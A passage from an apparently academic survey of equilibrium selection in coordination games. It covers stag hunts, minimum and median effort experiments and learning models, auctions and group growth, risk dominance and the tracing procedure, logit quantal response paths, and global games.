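This is zero at x = 2 − 1/α. The share of stag hunters rises below that point and falls above it. The point lies between 0 and 1/3 when α is between 1/2 and 3/5. With α = 0.55, any population that starts with some stag hunters but fewer than a third settles at 18%, while one that starts above a third reaches S,S.

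In the state where 18% of agents hunt stag, about 30% of pairs fail to match. Hunting stag earns 0.73 on average and hunting hare earns 1.18. Many agents with small samples still make the mistake of hunting stag, because a third of samples of two contain a stag. The population average is 1.10, little better than the 1 that each agent earns at H,H.

The mirror image of this state is much more valuable in the high-threshold game. Populations that start with more than two thirds hunting stag settle at 82% hunting stag and earn about 3.2 each. If everyone took samples of two, they would fall to H,H and earn 2 each. The informed agents keep hunting stag as long as it is the better reply, which stops the others' mistakes from spreading.

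Arigapudi and colleagues explain the result by the slope of the curve that relates the share of agents currently choosing an action to the probability that an agent will choose it. The curve runs from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. When all agents take samples of the same size, the curve has one steep stretch. The mixed resting point lies close to it, where a small rise in the share causes a larger rise in the probability. When sample sizes differ, the curve can have two steep stretches, one for each group. A resting point on the flatter part between them is stable because the probability there changes by less than the share does.

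Differences in precision can have the same effect as differences in sample size. In one example, matching pays 2.5 on one action and 1 on the other. If 55% of agents choose by the logit rule with a precision of about 1.8 and the rest with a precision of 100, a state with 21% playing the higher-paying action is stable. If all agents have the same precision, a comparable mixed state becomes stable only when that precision falls to about 1. At that precision, 27% of agents mistakenly choose the higher-paying action even when almost everyone they face plays the other one.

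In stag hunts, at least one equilibrium is always stable, so a population can end up there instead of in the mixed state. Populations can reach a mixed state from almost every start only if the two sides prefer different outcomes and enough agents observe just one other person. In one such game, each side values its preferred outcome five times as much as the other, and half of the agents on each side observe one person while the rest observe five. Each side then plays its preferred action 63% of the time, and more than half of all pairs fail to coordinate.

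These states last only if some agents go on relying on small samples, even though they would earn more if they knew what the population was doing. Arigapudi and colleagues argue that this might happen because new participants keep arriving and people tend to trust small samples too much. Their field examples are bargaining over houses and used cars, where professionals deal with people who have bought or sold only once or twice. In wholesale used-car auctions where the highest bid falls short of the seller's reserve price, about 35% of the negotiations that follow fail. This is consistent with the model, but the negotiations could also fail for reasons other than small samples. Arigapudi and colleagues propose a more direct laboratory test in which some players would see what the whole population did and others only what their own partner did.

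## Group games in which the lowest, middle or highest choice counts

In the games so far, agents met one partner at a time, but in many groups the outcome depends on all the members at once. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start without a quorum. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to sit and wait, so each member tries to arrive just as the quorum is complete. Everyone arriving on time is an equilibrium, and so is everyone arriving ten minutes late. The last person to arrive sets the starting time if the quorum is the whole faculty, and the person in the middle sets it if the quorum is half.

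Two experiments by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil produced opposite results. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) made payoffs depend on the lowest choice in the group. *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991) used the median, the middle choice when all are ranked.

### The minimum game and the median game

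In both games, each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest or the median effort. The payoffs in dollars were

minimum game: 0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort − 0.10 × own effort

median game: 0.60 + 0.10 × median effort − 0.05 × (median effort − own effort)²

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 | Median is 7 | Median is 4 | Median is 1 |
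|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.55 | −1.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

When everyone chooses the same effort, a player who changes alone earns less. In the minimum game, a player who drops one level saves $0.10 in effort but loses $0.20 because the minimum falls, and a player who rises one level pays $0.10 more without raising the minimum. In the median game, one player cannot move the median when all the others agree, so changing her effort only moves her away from it and lowers her payoff. Each game therefore has seven strict equilibria, one for each effort. Everyone earns $0.10 more for each level the whole group moves up, from $0.70 when all choose 1 to $1.30 when all choose 7.

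In the minimum game, van Huyck and colleagues had groups of 14 to 16 students play ten rounds. In the first round, 31% of the students chose effort 7 and only 2% chose effort 1. From the fourth round on, at least one player in every group chose 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players did.

The players understood the payoffs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points to a variation in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 never paid less than any other choice. In the first round, 84% chose 7, and 96% did so by the fifth. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the players were choosing 1 within five rounds. Seeing high effort while it was free did not convince them that others would keep choosing it once it was costly.

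Much of the difficulty of coordinating on high effort comes from how likely everyone else must be to choose it. Raising effort by one level costs a player $0.10 and brings in $0.20 if everyone else chooses at least that level, so it raises her expected earnings only if the probability of this is above one half. With one other player, that player must be more likely than not to choose the higher effort. With 14 others who choose independently, each must do so with probability above about 95%, because 0.95¹⁴ is about one half.

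Pairs who stayed together did far better than large groups. Within seven rounds, 90% of players in fixed pairs had reached effort 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, counts 12 of the 14 pairs as reaching the best equilibrium. When players changed partners every round, efforts showed no clear trend and converged very slowly. A player with a random partner does best to choose the population's median effort, since that is the highest effort the partner has at least an even chance of matching or exceeding. The population therefore responds as if it were playing a median game, even though payoffs depend on the pair's lower effort.

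The median game had groups of nine. In the version shown in the table, 15% of players began at effort 7. In a second version, anyone who missed the median got nothing, and 52% began at 7. A third version kept the penalty for distance from the median but removed the reward for a high median. The first-round median varied from group to group and was usually below 7. In all twelve groups across the three versions, play converged to the group's first-round median.

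### How the spread of beliefs creates a drift

Crawford first looked for an explanation in evolutionary stability, a population's ability to recover from a few deviations. In the minimum game, if one player drops to a lower effort, that effort becomes the best reply for everyone else, so only effort 1 is stable. In a median group of nine, four players can deviate without moving the median, so all seven equilibria are stable.

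This matches the broad pattern but does not explain how the minimum in a large group falls from, for example, 4 to 1. If players above the minimum move part of the way towards it and nobody goes below it, the minimum never falls, and the group converges on the lowest effort of the first round. In the experiments, however, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it still could.

Crawford's model, which he published in 1995, adds players who keep disagreeing. It describes each player's belief by the effort that she thinks best, which can be any number and not only a whole one. Let y(t) be the group's lowest or median effort in round t. In a simplified version, player i starts at

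x(i, 0) = m(0) + shock(i, 0)

and then follows the rule

x(i, t) = g·y(t − 1) + (1 − g)·x(i, t − 1) + shock(i, t).

Here m(0) is the average starting effort, and g, between 0 and 1, measures how far players move towards the last announcement. If g is 1, they move all the way to it. If g shrinks as evidence accumulates, the rule is a form of fictitious play. The shocks are independent, with mean zero. They represent differences in people's first guesses and in how they later interpret the same announcement. The shocks shrink over time as players learn to predict one another.

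Let m(t) be the expected average effort and σ(t) the standard deviation of efforts around it, which we can call the belief spread. The lowest, median or highest of n efforts will on average lie some number μ of belief spreads from the average effort. If beliefs follow a normal distribution, μ depends only on n and on which of the ranked efforts sets the payoffs. Everyone closes a share g of the gap between herself and y(t), and the new shocks cancel out on average, so

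m(t + 1) = m(t) + g·μ·σ(t).

This is the drift. It is downwards if μ is negative, upwards if μ is positive, and zero if μ is zero. Meanwhile, the spread changes according to

σ(t + 1)² = (1 − g)²·σ(t)² + variance of the new shocks.

Moving towards a common announcement pulls players together, and new shocks push them apart again. Crawford proves that if the variances of the shocks add up to a finite total, the group settles on a single common effort with probability 1. On average, this effort is close to

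m(0) + g·μ·S,

where S is the sum of the belief spreads over all rounds.

μ is −1.74 for the lowest of 15 normal draws, −0.56 for the lower of two, 0 for the median and +1.74 for the highest of 15. Suppose efforts start with a spread of 1.5 levels and g is 0.25. In a group of 15, the lowest effort will on average be 2.6 levels below the mean, and the mean will fall by 0.65 levels in one round. In a pair, the mean will fall by 0.21 levels. In a median group, players above the median move down and those below it move up, and the mean stays where it was.

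In these group games, the direction of symmetric dispersion's effect depends on whether the lowest, middle or highest effort sets the payoffs, because everyone has to adjust to that part of the distribution. In two-action games, the effect depends on the threshold q* instead.

### Putting in the estimates

Crawford estimated the model from the players' choices in each experiment. The large minimum groups started with a higher average belief (5.45) than the groups in two of the three median versions (about 4.7). In the third version, which paid nothing for missing the median, the average was 6.26. Starting optimism therefore cannot explain why the minimum groups ended lower.

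For the minimum groups, g was 0.25. S is difficult to estimate, but Crawford thought it very unlikely to be below 10. The expected final effort is then at most

5.45 − 1.74 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.10,

which is almost the lowest possible. When he simulated the estimated model, 500 of 500 large minimum groups went to the bottom, as he reports in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection* (1998).

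The same formula can be applied to other group sizes by changing only μ. The results can be compared with Weber's tally of minimum-game experiments, which records each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Players | Expected lowest effort, in belief spreads from the mean | Final effort by the formula | Groups with a lowest effort of 7 | Groups with a lowest effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
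| 2 | −0.56 | 4.0 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | −0.85 | 3.3 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | −1.27 | 2.3 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | −1.42 | 1.9 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | −1.74 (for 15) | 1.1 | 0% | 100% |

The formula gets the order right, and for groups of three its value is close to the average of the observed minima, about 3.1. It fails for fixed pairs, predicting a mild fall when most pairs climbed to 7. The model assumes that players ignore their own influence on the outcome, which is reasonable in a group of 15 but not in a pair. A player who stays at 7 for a few rounds gives her partner a reason to choose a higher number, and the partner's first step up raises both players' payoffs. Crawford therefore leaves fixed pairs out of his explanation.

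The estimates also show how much continuing disagreement matters. If players differed only in their first guesses, the spread would shrink by a factor of 1 − g each round, S would be σ(0)/g, and the total drift would be μ·σ(0). A group of 15 that began at 5.45 with a spread of 1.5 would then settle at about 2.8, the expected minimum of the first round. To produce the estimated drift of at least 4.35 levels, first guesses alone would need a starting spread of at least 2.5 levels. Players here renew the spread each time they interpret an announcement differently, whereas in the model of Hu and colleagues everyone reads the same evidence in the same way and the spread only shrinks.

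In the median groups, the drift is zero, but chance still affects the median because the shocks in any one round may not cancel exactly. In the estimated model, the first median accounts for 46% of the variation in the final median in the version shown in the table, 58% in the version without a reward for higher medians, and 81% in the version that paid nothing for missing the median. All twelve groups stayed at their first median, which is therefore a slightly more consistent result than one should expect.

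Crawford fitted the average starting belief, the adjustment rate and the size of the shocks separately to each experiment, so a close match between the model and those experiments is not a successful prediction. But μ follows from the rules of the game and the assumption of normal beliefs, and it accounts for most of the contrast between the large median and minimum groups. The median groups had nine members and the minimum groups about 15, but this difference affects the comparison little, since the expected minimum of nine draws is still 1.49 belief spreads below the mean.

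### Letting the optimists play

If the spread of beliefs harms a group because the pessimists hold it back, one remedy is to keep them out. In an experiment published in 1993, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play the nine-person median game. Before each of 10 to 15 rounds, 18 students bid for nine places. The price rose step by step, students held up cards while they were willing to pay it, and those who dropped out could not come back. The auction ended when nine or fewer remained, and all nine players paid the same price. If fewer than nine remained, the experimenters filled the empty places at random from those who had just dropped out, and everyone paid the price before the last rise. They announced the price before play and the median afterwards.

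All six groups that played this game without an auction settled below effort 7. When places in the game were auctioned, all eight groups were choosing effort 7 within three to five rounds. A place is worth at most $1.20 if the median is 6 and $1.30 if it is 7. Every group bid the price above $1.20, so players could avoid a loss only if the median was 7.

Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *What Price Coordination?*, extend the learning model to explain this. The auction affects the distribution of beliefs in two ways, the first of which is selection. Students who expect a high median will pay more to play, so the nine who play are roughly the nine most optimistic of the 18. The median of these nine is the fifth-highest belief among all 18, at about the 75th percentile. For the fifth-highest of 18 normal draws, μ is +0.66, compared with 0 without an auction. The starting point is therefore higher,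 and the dispersion of beliefs among the 18 now raises effort.

Second, a player who sees the others pay $1.25 can infer that they expect a median of 7 and intend to play accordingly. Game theorists call this inference forward induction. It raises the beliefs of the players who are already in and brings those beliefs closer together. Crawford and Broseta estimate that selection and drift account for roughly half of the auction's effect and forward induction for the other half.

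Forward induction alone could not have produced this result. If everyone bids up to $0.70 and then chooses effort 1, nobody pays more than the game will return, so this outcome is also consistent with players drawing the right conclusions from the price. The same holds for each of the other equilibria. The price starts moving towards the top because players' beliefs differ and the most optimistic bidders set it.

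Crawford warns that a moderately competitive auction may not be enough to prevent poor coordination in a large group playing a minimum game, and the same approximation shows why. If 18 people bid for nine places, the lowest effort among the winners is the ninth-highest of 18, which is on average 0.07 belief spreads above the mean. This removes the downward drift but creates almost no upward drift, so any rise would have to come from forward induction. If they bid for 15 places, the lowest winner is 0.85 spreads below the mean. That is about half the gap for 15 players without an auction, so effort would still drift downwards. Stronger competition helps in the model, both by selecting more optimistic players and by raising the price.

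### Growing a large group from a pair

Auctions work only if some people can be left out, so Weber tried a remedy for groups that must include everyone. Since pairs usually reach effort 7 and large groups never do, he started with a pair and added the others slowly.

Weber's version of the minimum game lowered every payoff by $0.40 but was otherwise the same. Each session had twelve students. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start for 12 rounds, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. The growth sessions lasted 22 rounds. Only two students played for the first five or six rounds, and the others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew from the beginning. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest effort of every earlier round, and everyone knew they had. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and didn't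 know what the group had done.

| Session type | Lowest effort in the fourth round with all 12 playing | Players choosing 7 in that round |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grown, newcomers know the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grown, newcomers do not know it | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

In three of the nine sessions with a known history, the minimum effort stayed at 7 as the group grew from two players to twelve. No earlier experiment with the minimum game had produced a group of twelve that coordinated on 7 without communication. In three other sessions, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth player joined, but it stayed above 1 until the group had at least nine members.

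The evidence for growth is only suggestive. Players in a session influence one another, so whole sessions should be compared, and there are few of them. Comparing sessions gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.1 for the difference between the grown groups with a known history and the controls, and 0.07 for the difference between the two kinds of grown group. The three groups that reached twelve players at effort 7 are harder to dismiss, because that outcome had never occurred before.

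To explain the result, Weber adds newcomers to Crawford's model. A newcomer who knows the history starts from her own first guess and moves part of the way towards the last minimum, as if she had already played a round. A newcomer who doesn't know the history acts on her first guess alone. The other players know this and become less sure of what to expect, so the spread of everyone's beliefs widens.

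Slow growth with a known history limits the spread of beliefs at each stage. In a pair, the lower of the two efforts is not far below the average, so the downward drift in effort is weak. By the time the group is large enough for a single low choice to be likely, the early members' beliefs have converged. Newcomers then enter with high beliefs close to everyone else's. Weber proves that, in every round, efforts in such a group are more likely to be high than in a group that starts at full size.

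Newcomers who don't know the group's history choose with the same spread as first-time players. In the original minimum game, 31% of first-time players chose 7. If each of ten newcomers had the same chance of choosing 7, all ten would do so in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. In Weber's three sessions in which newcomers didn't know the history, at least six of the ten chose less than 7 on their first turn. The minimum was below 7 by the time there were four players and had fallen to 1 by the time there were eight.

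The model predicts only a better chance of success, and it may understate how far newcomers adjust their choices. With Crawford's estimates for large minimum groups, a newcomer whose first guess was 5.45 would move only to about 5.8 after seeing a minimum of 7. In the three most successful sessions, ten newcomers in a row chose 7, so they seem to have responded more strongly to a long record of 7s than a single adjustment step would suggest.

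Players also formed beliefs about growth itself. The minimum fell 34 times in the growth sessions, and 24 of those falls coincided with a newcomer's arrival. In one session, the group's history was common knowledge, but it led players to expect the minimum to drop by one whenever the group grew. Several lowered their effort in advance, which made the expectation come true.

In a companion experiment, Weber let one participant act as manager and choose how fast to add people. All four managers at first grew their groups too quickly, and the minimum effort dropped. Two of them started over with fewer players and added the rest more slowly, and their groups of twelve reached minimums of 6 and 7.

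## Theories that start from one fixed belief: risk dominance, the tracing procedure and the logit path

In the learning models so far, starting beliefs came from outside the game, from habit, history or a first guess. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead try to work out from the payoffs alone what rational players should expect of one another.

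Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces the theory to three postulates. The theory must recommend exactly one way of playing each game, and the recommendation must be self-enforcing and depend only on the game's mathematical structure. Two villages that face the same stag hunt therefore get the same recommendation, even if one has hunted stag for generations and the other never has.

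That is a strong demand, and a theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues, which van Damme reports, shows one of its drawbacks. Take the equilibrium H,H of a stag hunt. We can add players and actions to make a larger game whose only equilibrium has the two hunters playing H,H. Once the added players commit to their parts, the hunters face the original stag hunt again. If a theory's recommendation must not change when some players commit to following it, the theory must allow H,H in the stag hunt. The same construction works for S,S, so such a theory cannot choose between the two equilibria.

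Harsanyi and Selten's theory builds a list of candidate equilibria and eliminates the weaker ones. Payoff dominance takes priority over risk dominance, so the theory selects S,S in both example games regardless of what the players believe. The theory uses risk dominance only when no candidate is better for everyone. If risk dominance took priority, the theory would select H,H in the high-threshold game.

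### A starting belief derived from the payoffs

Harsanyi and Selten derive the starting belief by supposing that everyone knows the solution is either S,S or H,H but not which one. Each player assumes that the other already knows which it is. She gives probability z to S,S and 1 − z to H,H, and hunts stag if z is above the threshold q*.

The other player can follow this reasoning but does not know her z. Harsanyi and Selten have him treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He therefore starts out believing that she will hunt stag with probability 1 − q*, the probability that z exceeds q*. He should hunt stag if 1 − q* is greater than q*, which means q* is below 1/2.

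In the low-threshold game, the starting belief is 2/3, and S has an expected payoff of 2.67, compared with 1.67 for H. In the high-threshold game, the belief is 1/3, and S has an expected payoff of 1.33, compared with 2.33 for H. A fifty-fifty guess ranks S and H the same way as the starting belief does in each game, but to form the starting belief, the players spread their uncertainty evenly over each other's guesses instead of over each other's actions.

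The starting belief also equals the average response of a population whose members hold beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and choose exact best replies. Any distribution of guesses that is symmetric around 1/2 selects the same equilibrium as the even spread, but a skewed one may not. Suppose each player in the low-threshold game thought the other's z was distributed like the lowest of three random draws from the even spread. The probability that z exceeds 1/3 would be (2/3)³, or about 0.30. That is below the threshold of 1/3, so both would hunt hare.

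Harsanyi and Selten also justify risk dominance with axioms that don't mention beliefs. Under these axioms, neither equilibrium dominates if the two players are in mirror-image positions and prefer different equilibria. Making an equilibrium more attractive to one player can only help it, and two games with the same best replies must have the same ranking of equilibria.

We can apply these axioms to the example games. Suppose a mismatch pays nothing, S,S pays 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and H,H pays 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The players' positions mirror each other, so neither equilibrium dominates. The thresholds are 1/3 for the first player and 2/3 for the second. If we raise the second player's payoff at S,S from 1 to 4, her threshold falls to 1/3 and S,S dominates. The low-threshold game has the same best replies as this one, so S,S dominates there too. If we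 instead raise the first player's payoff at H,H from 1 to 4, both thresholds are 2/3, as in the high-threshold game, and H,H dominates in both games.

Payoff dominance violates the axiom about best replies, because two games with the same best replies can differ in which equilibrium is better. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory therefore violates the axiom too.

### The tracing procedure

The starting belief, or prior, usually contradicts the plans it leads to. In the low-threshold game, each player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 2/3, but both then plan to do so with certainty. Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure gradually removes this contradiction. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, a player's payoff is

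t × (payoff against the other's current plan) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior).

At t = 0 each player faces only the prior, and at t = 1 they play the real game. The procedure starts from the best replies to the prior and follows the equilibrium as t rises. Van Damme interprets t as the players' confidence in the solution they are approaching.

Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so a player at stage t acts as if she believed that the other would hunt stag with probability

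(1 − t) × prior + t × plan,

where the plan is 1 for stag and 0 for hare. The table gives this blended belief for several priors that both players share.

| Game | Prior for stag | Belief at t = 0 | Belief at t = 1/2 | Belief at t = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-threshold, theory's own prior | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | S,S |
| Low-threshold, pessimistic prior | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | H,H |
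| High-threshold, theory's own prior | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | H,H |
| High-threshold, pessimistic prior | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | H,H |
| High-threshold, optimistic prior | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | S,S |

When the players share a prior, the tracing procedure keeps their first best reply, so the prior determines the result. The boundary is q*, as it is for a population with a shared belief and exact best replies. If t = n/(λ + n), the procedure's formula gives the same belief as a player in fictitious play would have if their prior were worth λ observations and they had seen the planned action n times in a row. Harsanyi and Selten's players, however, go through this process in their heads before the game instead of watching one another play.

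If the priors differ, the players may begin with conflicting plans. Van Damme takes a game with the payoffs of the high-threshold game and lets p₁ and p₂ be the prior probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt stag. If p₁ is below 2/3 and p₂ is above it, player 1 plans stag and player 2 plans hare. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's plan, and the first to switch determines the equilibrium. Player 2 switches to stag first if p₁ + p₂/2 is greater than 1, and player 1 switches to hare first if it is less.

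We found the same boundary for two villages under best-response dynamics. The blended beliefs move in a straight line from the priors towards the current plans, just as the villages' shares of stag hunters do. If we draw the two priors at random, the procedure therefore leads to S,S with probability 5/6 in the low-threshold game and 1/6 in the high-threshold game. On the boundary, both players want to switch at the same moment and the path forks. From there, Harsanyi and Selten's logarithmic version, which adds a small penalty for never using an action, leads to the mixed equilibrium.

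Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, calls the set of priors that lead to an equilibrium its source set and points out that players may lack the information to settle on a single prior. A source set need not be convex, so replacing a set of priors with their average can change which equilibrium is reached. In the high-threshold game, the priors (0.45, 1) and (1, 0.45) both lead to H,H, but their average, (0.725, 0.725), leads to S,S.

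With more than two players, the details of the prior matter more. Van Damme describes a group stag hunt in which a stag hunter gets 1 if all n players hunt stag and nothing otherwise, while a hare is always worth x. By the same reasoning as before, the prior probability that each player hunts stag is 1 − x. The probability that all the others hunt stag is then (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and "all stag" is risk-dominant if this exceeds x. The threshold for x falls from 0.50 with two players to 0.38 with three, 0.28 with five and 0.18 with ten.

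Oddly, this calculation has a player treat the others as a block that plays either all stag or all hare when she forms her first guess, but as independent when she responds to the prior. Werner Güth objected to the block assumption and proposed independent guesses about each opponent from the start. With three players, that lowers the highest hare value at which all-stag is risk-dominant from 0.38 to about 0.21. For hares worth 0.3, the risk-dominant equilibrium thus depends on a modelling choice that the payoffs don't determine. When a game has more than two equilibria, risk dominance can also be circular, with each equilibrium dominated by another.

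### The logit path

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, offer another way to select one equilibrium from a fixed start. At precision zero, the logit rule makes all players choose uniformly at random, so there is only one quantal response equilibrium. As precision rises, in almost all games this equilibrium follows a connected path, called the principal branch, that ends at a single Nash equilibrium.

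In the low-threshold game, the equilibria in which both players behave alike satisfy

ln[q/(1 − q)] = β(3q − 1).

In the high-threshold game, 3q − 2 replaces 3q − 1. The two paths mirror each other.

| Precision | Probability of stag, low-threshold game | Probability of stag, high-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

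The path in the low-threshold game can't turn towards H,H, because it would have to pass through 1/2 again. At q = 1/2, the expected payoff from stag is half a unit higher than from hare, so at any positive precision more than half the players hunt stag and 1/2 is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium near H,H exists only above a precision of about 3.1. It first appears at a belief of roughly 0.12, when the path is already at 0.998.

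Suppose precision is low when a population begins to play and rises slowly enough for beliefs to adjust. In the low-threshold game, nearly everyone is hunting stag by the time H,H becomes possible, whatever they believed at the start. In the high-threshold game, the same process takes every population to H,H. Starting beliefs and their spread decide the outcome only if agents are fairly precise from the beginning.

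Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, compares the logit path to the tracing procedure and uses the logit path to compute equilibria in large games. The software Gambit uses the same method. In both procedures, the influence of the other players' behaviour starts at zero and increases. The logit path always starts from uniform play, while Harsanyi and Selten's prior depends on the threshold.

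Turocy also concludes that the path ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. This holds for the stag hunt, but not when one side's stakes are much smaller. In the earlier game, the row population prefers action A if more than 60% of the column population plays it, and the column population prefers A if more than 30% of the row population does, so A is risk-dominant. If we divide the column population's payoffs by a thousand, its members still choose almost at random when the row population has become quite precise. About half of the column population then plays A, which is less than 60%, so the row population settles on B. The column population also moves to B once its own choices become precise enough.

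Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, likewise need conditions on the payoffs to show that the path reaches a particular equilibrium in coordination games. Where their conditions hold, the result applies to any noise, logit or otherwise, that treats players and actions alike and depends only on payoff differences.

Starting from uniform play also makes the result depend on how we list the actions. Suppose hunters in the low-threshold game can catch a hare with a net, a snare or a bow, and all three methods give the same payoff. At precision zero, only a quarter of the hunters choose stag. This is below the threshold of 1/3, so the share falls as precision rises, and the path ends with everyone hunting hare. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure merges equivalent actions before forming the prior, so the extra methods don't affect its result here.

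The path can also fork. If hunting hare pays 2.5 against a stag hunter and 1.5 against a hare hunter, q* is 1/2 and the path stays at 1/2 until precision reaches 4/3. There it splits into three branches, which lead to S,S, H,H and the mixed equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) examines how such splits make tracing difficult. In the stag hunt, any small difference between the two actions removes the fork, and the path then goes to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

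### Should payoff dominance come first?

Harsanyi and Selten knew that payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict in games such as the high-threshold game. They put payoff dominance first because they thought that risk matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do, and that this uncertainty disappears when one equilibrium is best for everyone. As van Damme puts it, they assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality.

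Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, challenged the idea that players could make S,S safe by agreeing on it. He argued that a promise to hunt stag carries no information. This applies to both example games, since even a player who plans to hunt hare earns one unit more if the other hunts stag.

The argument depends on payoffs that do not affect best replies. The low-threshold game has the same best replies as a version that gives 2 for S,S, 1 for H,H and 0 for a mismatch. In that version, a player who intends to hunt hare wants the other to hunt hare too. She has no reason to propose stag, so a proposal to hunt stag is credible. Risk dominance, the tracing procedure and the logit path give the same result for both versions, although an agreement should be worth more in the second.

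In the postscript to their book, Harsanyi and Selten accepted the argument, writing that "free communication among the players in itself might not help" and that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must build it into the definition. If even an explicit agreement gives players no reason to trust each other, it is hard to see how silent reasoning about the same payoffs could. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) instead stopped comparing payoffs across equilibria. He looked for the least risky equilibrium by considering all of them at once rather than comparing risks pair by pair.

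One reply to Aumann is that people don't always decide first and speak afterwards. In Charness's experiment, messages worked when senders wrote them before choosing and failed when senders had already chosen. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2000) also found that communication moved play towards the better equilibrium, but its effect depended on the payoffs, as one would expect from Aumann's reasoning. These results are about how people behave, so they don't show that a perfectly rational player should believe a promise.

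Gold and Colman distinguish group reasoning, their defence of payoff dominance, from caring about the other player. If each player in the high-threshold game gives equal weight to both payoffs, a mismatch is worth 1.5 to each. The threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/6, which makes S,S risk-dominant, but H,H is still an equilibrium. Concern for others therefore makes hunting stag less risky but doesn't settle what either player should expect the other to do.

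Reasoning as a group also raises the question of which group. In an example of van Damme's, a third player can end the game, giving everyone 1, or let the first two players coordinate on one of two outcomes. One gives all three players 2, and the other gives the first two 3 each and the third nothing. All three prefer getting 2 each to ending the game, but once the third player lets the others play, those two do better by agreeing on the outcome that gives them 3. If the third player expects them to reason as a pair, she will end the game.

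## Theories with private information: global games

Harsanyi and Selten had to assume what players first believe about each other. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) found that a small uncertainty about payoffs can supply these beliefs. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a wide range of possible games, and each player observes them with a slight private error. An action is dominated if another one pays more whatever the other player does. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in games with two players and two actions, players who rule out dominated actions step by step must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish.

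### From the extremes to the switching point

Suppose a hare is worth x whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both do it and 0 to a hunter who does it alone. If both hunters know x, the threshold q* is x/4. If x is below 0, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and if x is above 4, hare is. If x is between 0 and 4, S,S and H,H are both equilibria.

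In their stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson think of x as a measure of how many hares are in the forest. Each hunter looks around and forms an estimate equal to x plus an independent error. Before looking, the hunters consider all values of x equally likely over a range that extends from below 0 to above 4.

A hunter who estimates a hare's value at above 4 hunts hare. If her estimate is exactly 4, the other hunter's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers, so he hunts hare with a probability of at least one half. Stag is then worth at most 2 to her and a hare is worth 4, so she hunts hare too, as do hunters with estimates slightly below 4. Every hunter can work this out, so the same argument can be repeated from the new, lower bound.

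Once everyone hunts hare above some bound k, the next bound k′ solves

k′ = 4 × (probability that the other's estimate is below k, given one's own estimate k′).

The same argument runs upwards from 0, below which everyone hunts stag. The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Rounds of reasoning | Everyone hunts hare above | Everyone hunts stag below |
|---|---|---|
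| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The bounds meet at 2. A hunter whose estimate equals the upper bound can expect at most 2 from stag, so the upper bound keeps falling as long as it is above 2. With errors a tenth as large, the first round lowers the upper bound only from 4 to 3.93, so the bounds take many more rounds to meet, but they still meet at 2.

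If the true x is 3 and errors are tiny, both hunters therefore hunt hare, even though each is almost certain that x is close to 3 and that both would do better with the stag. She thinks that he may think that she may think, and so on, that hares are worth more than 4. So the facts are not common knowledge, which would require everyone to know them, to know that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

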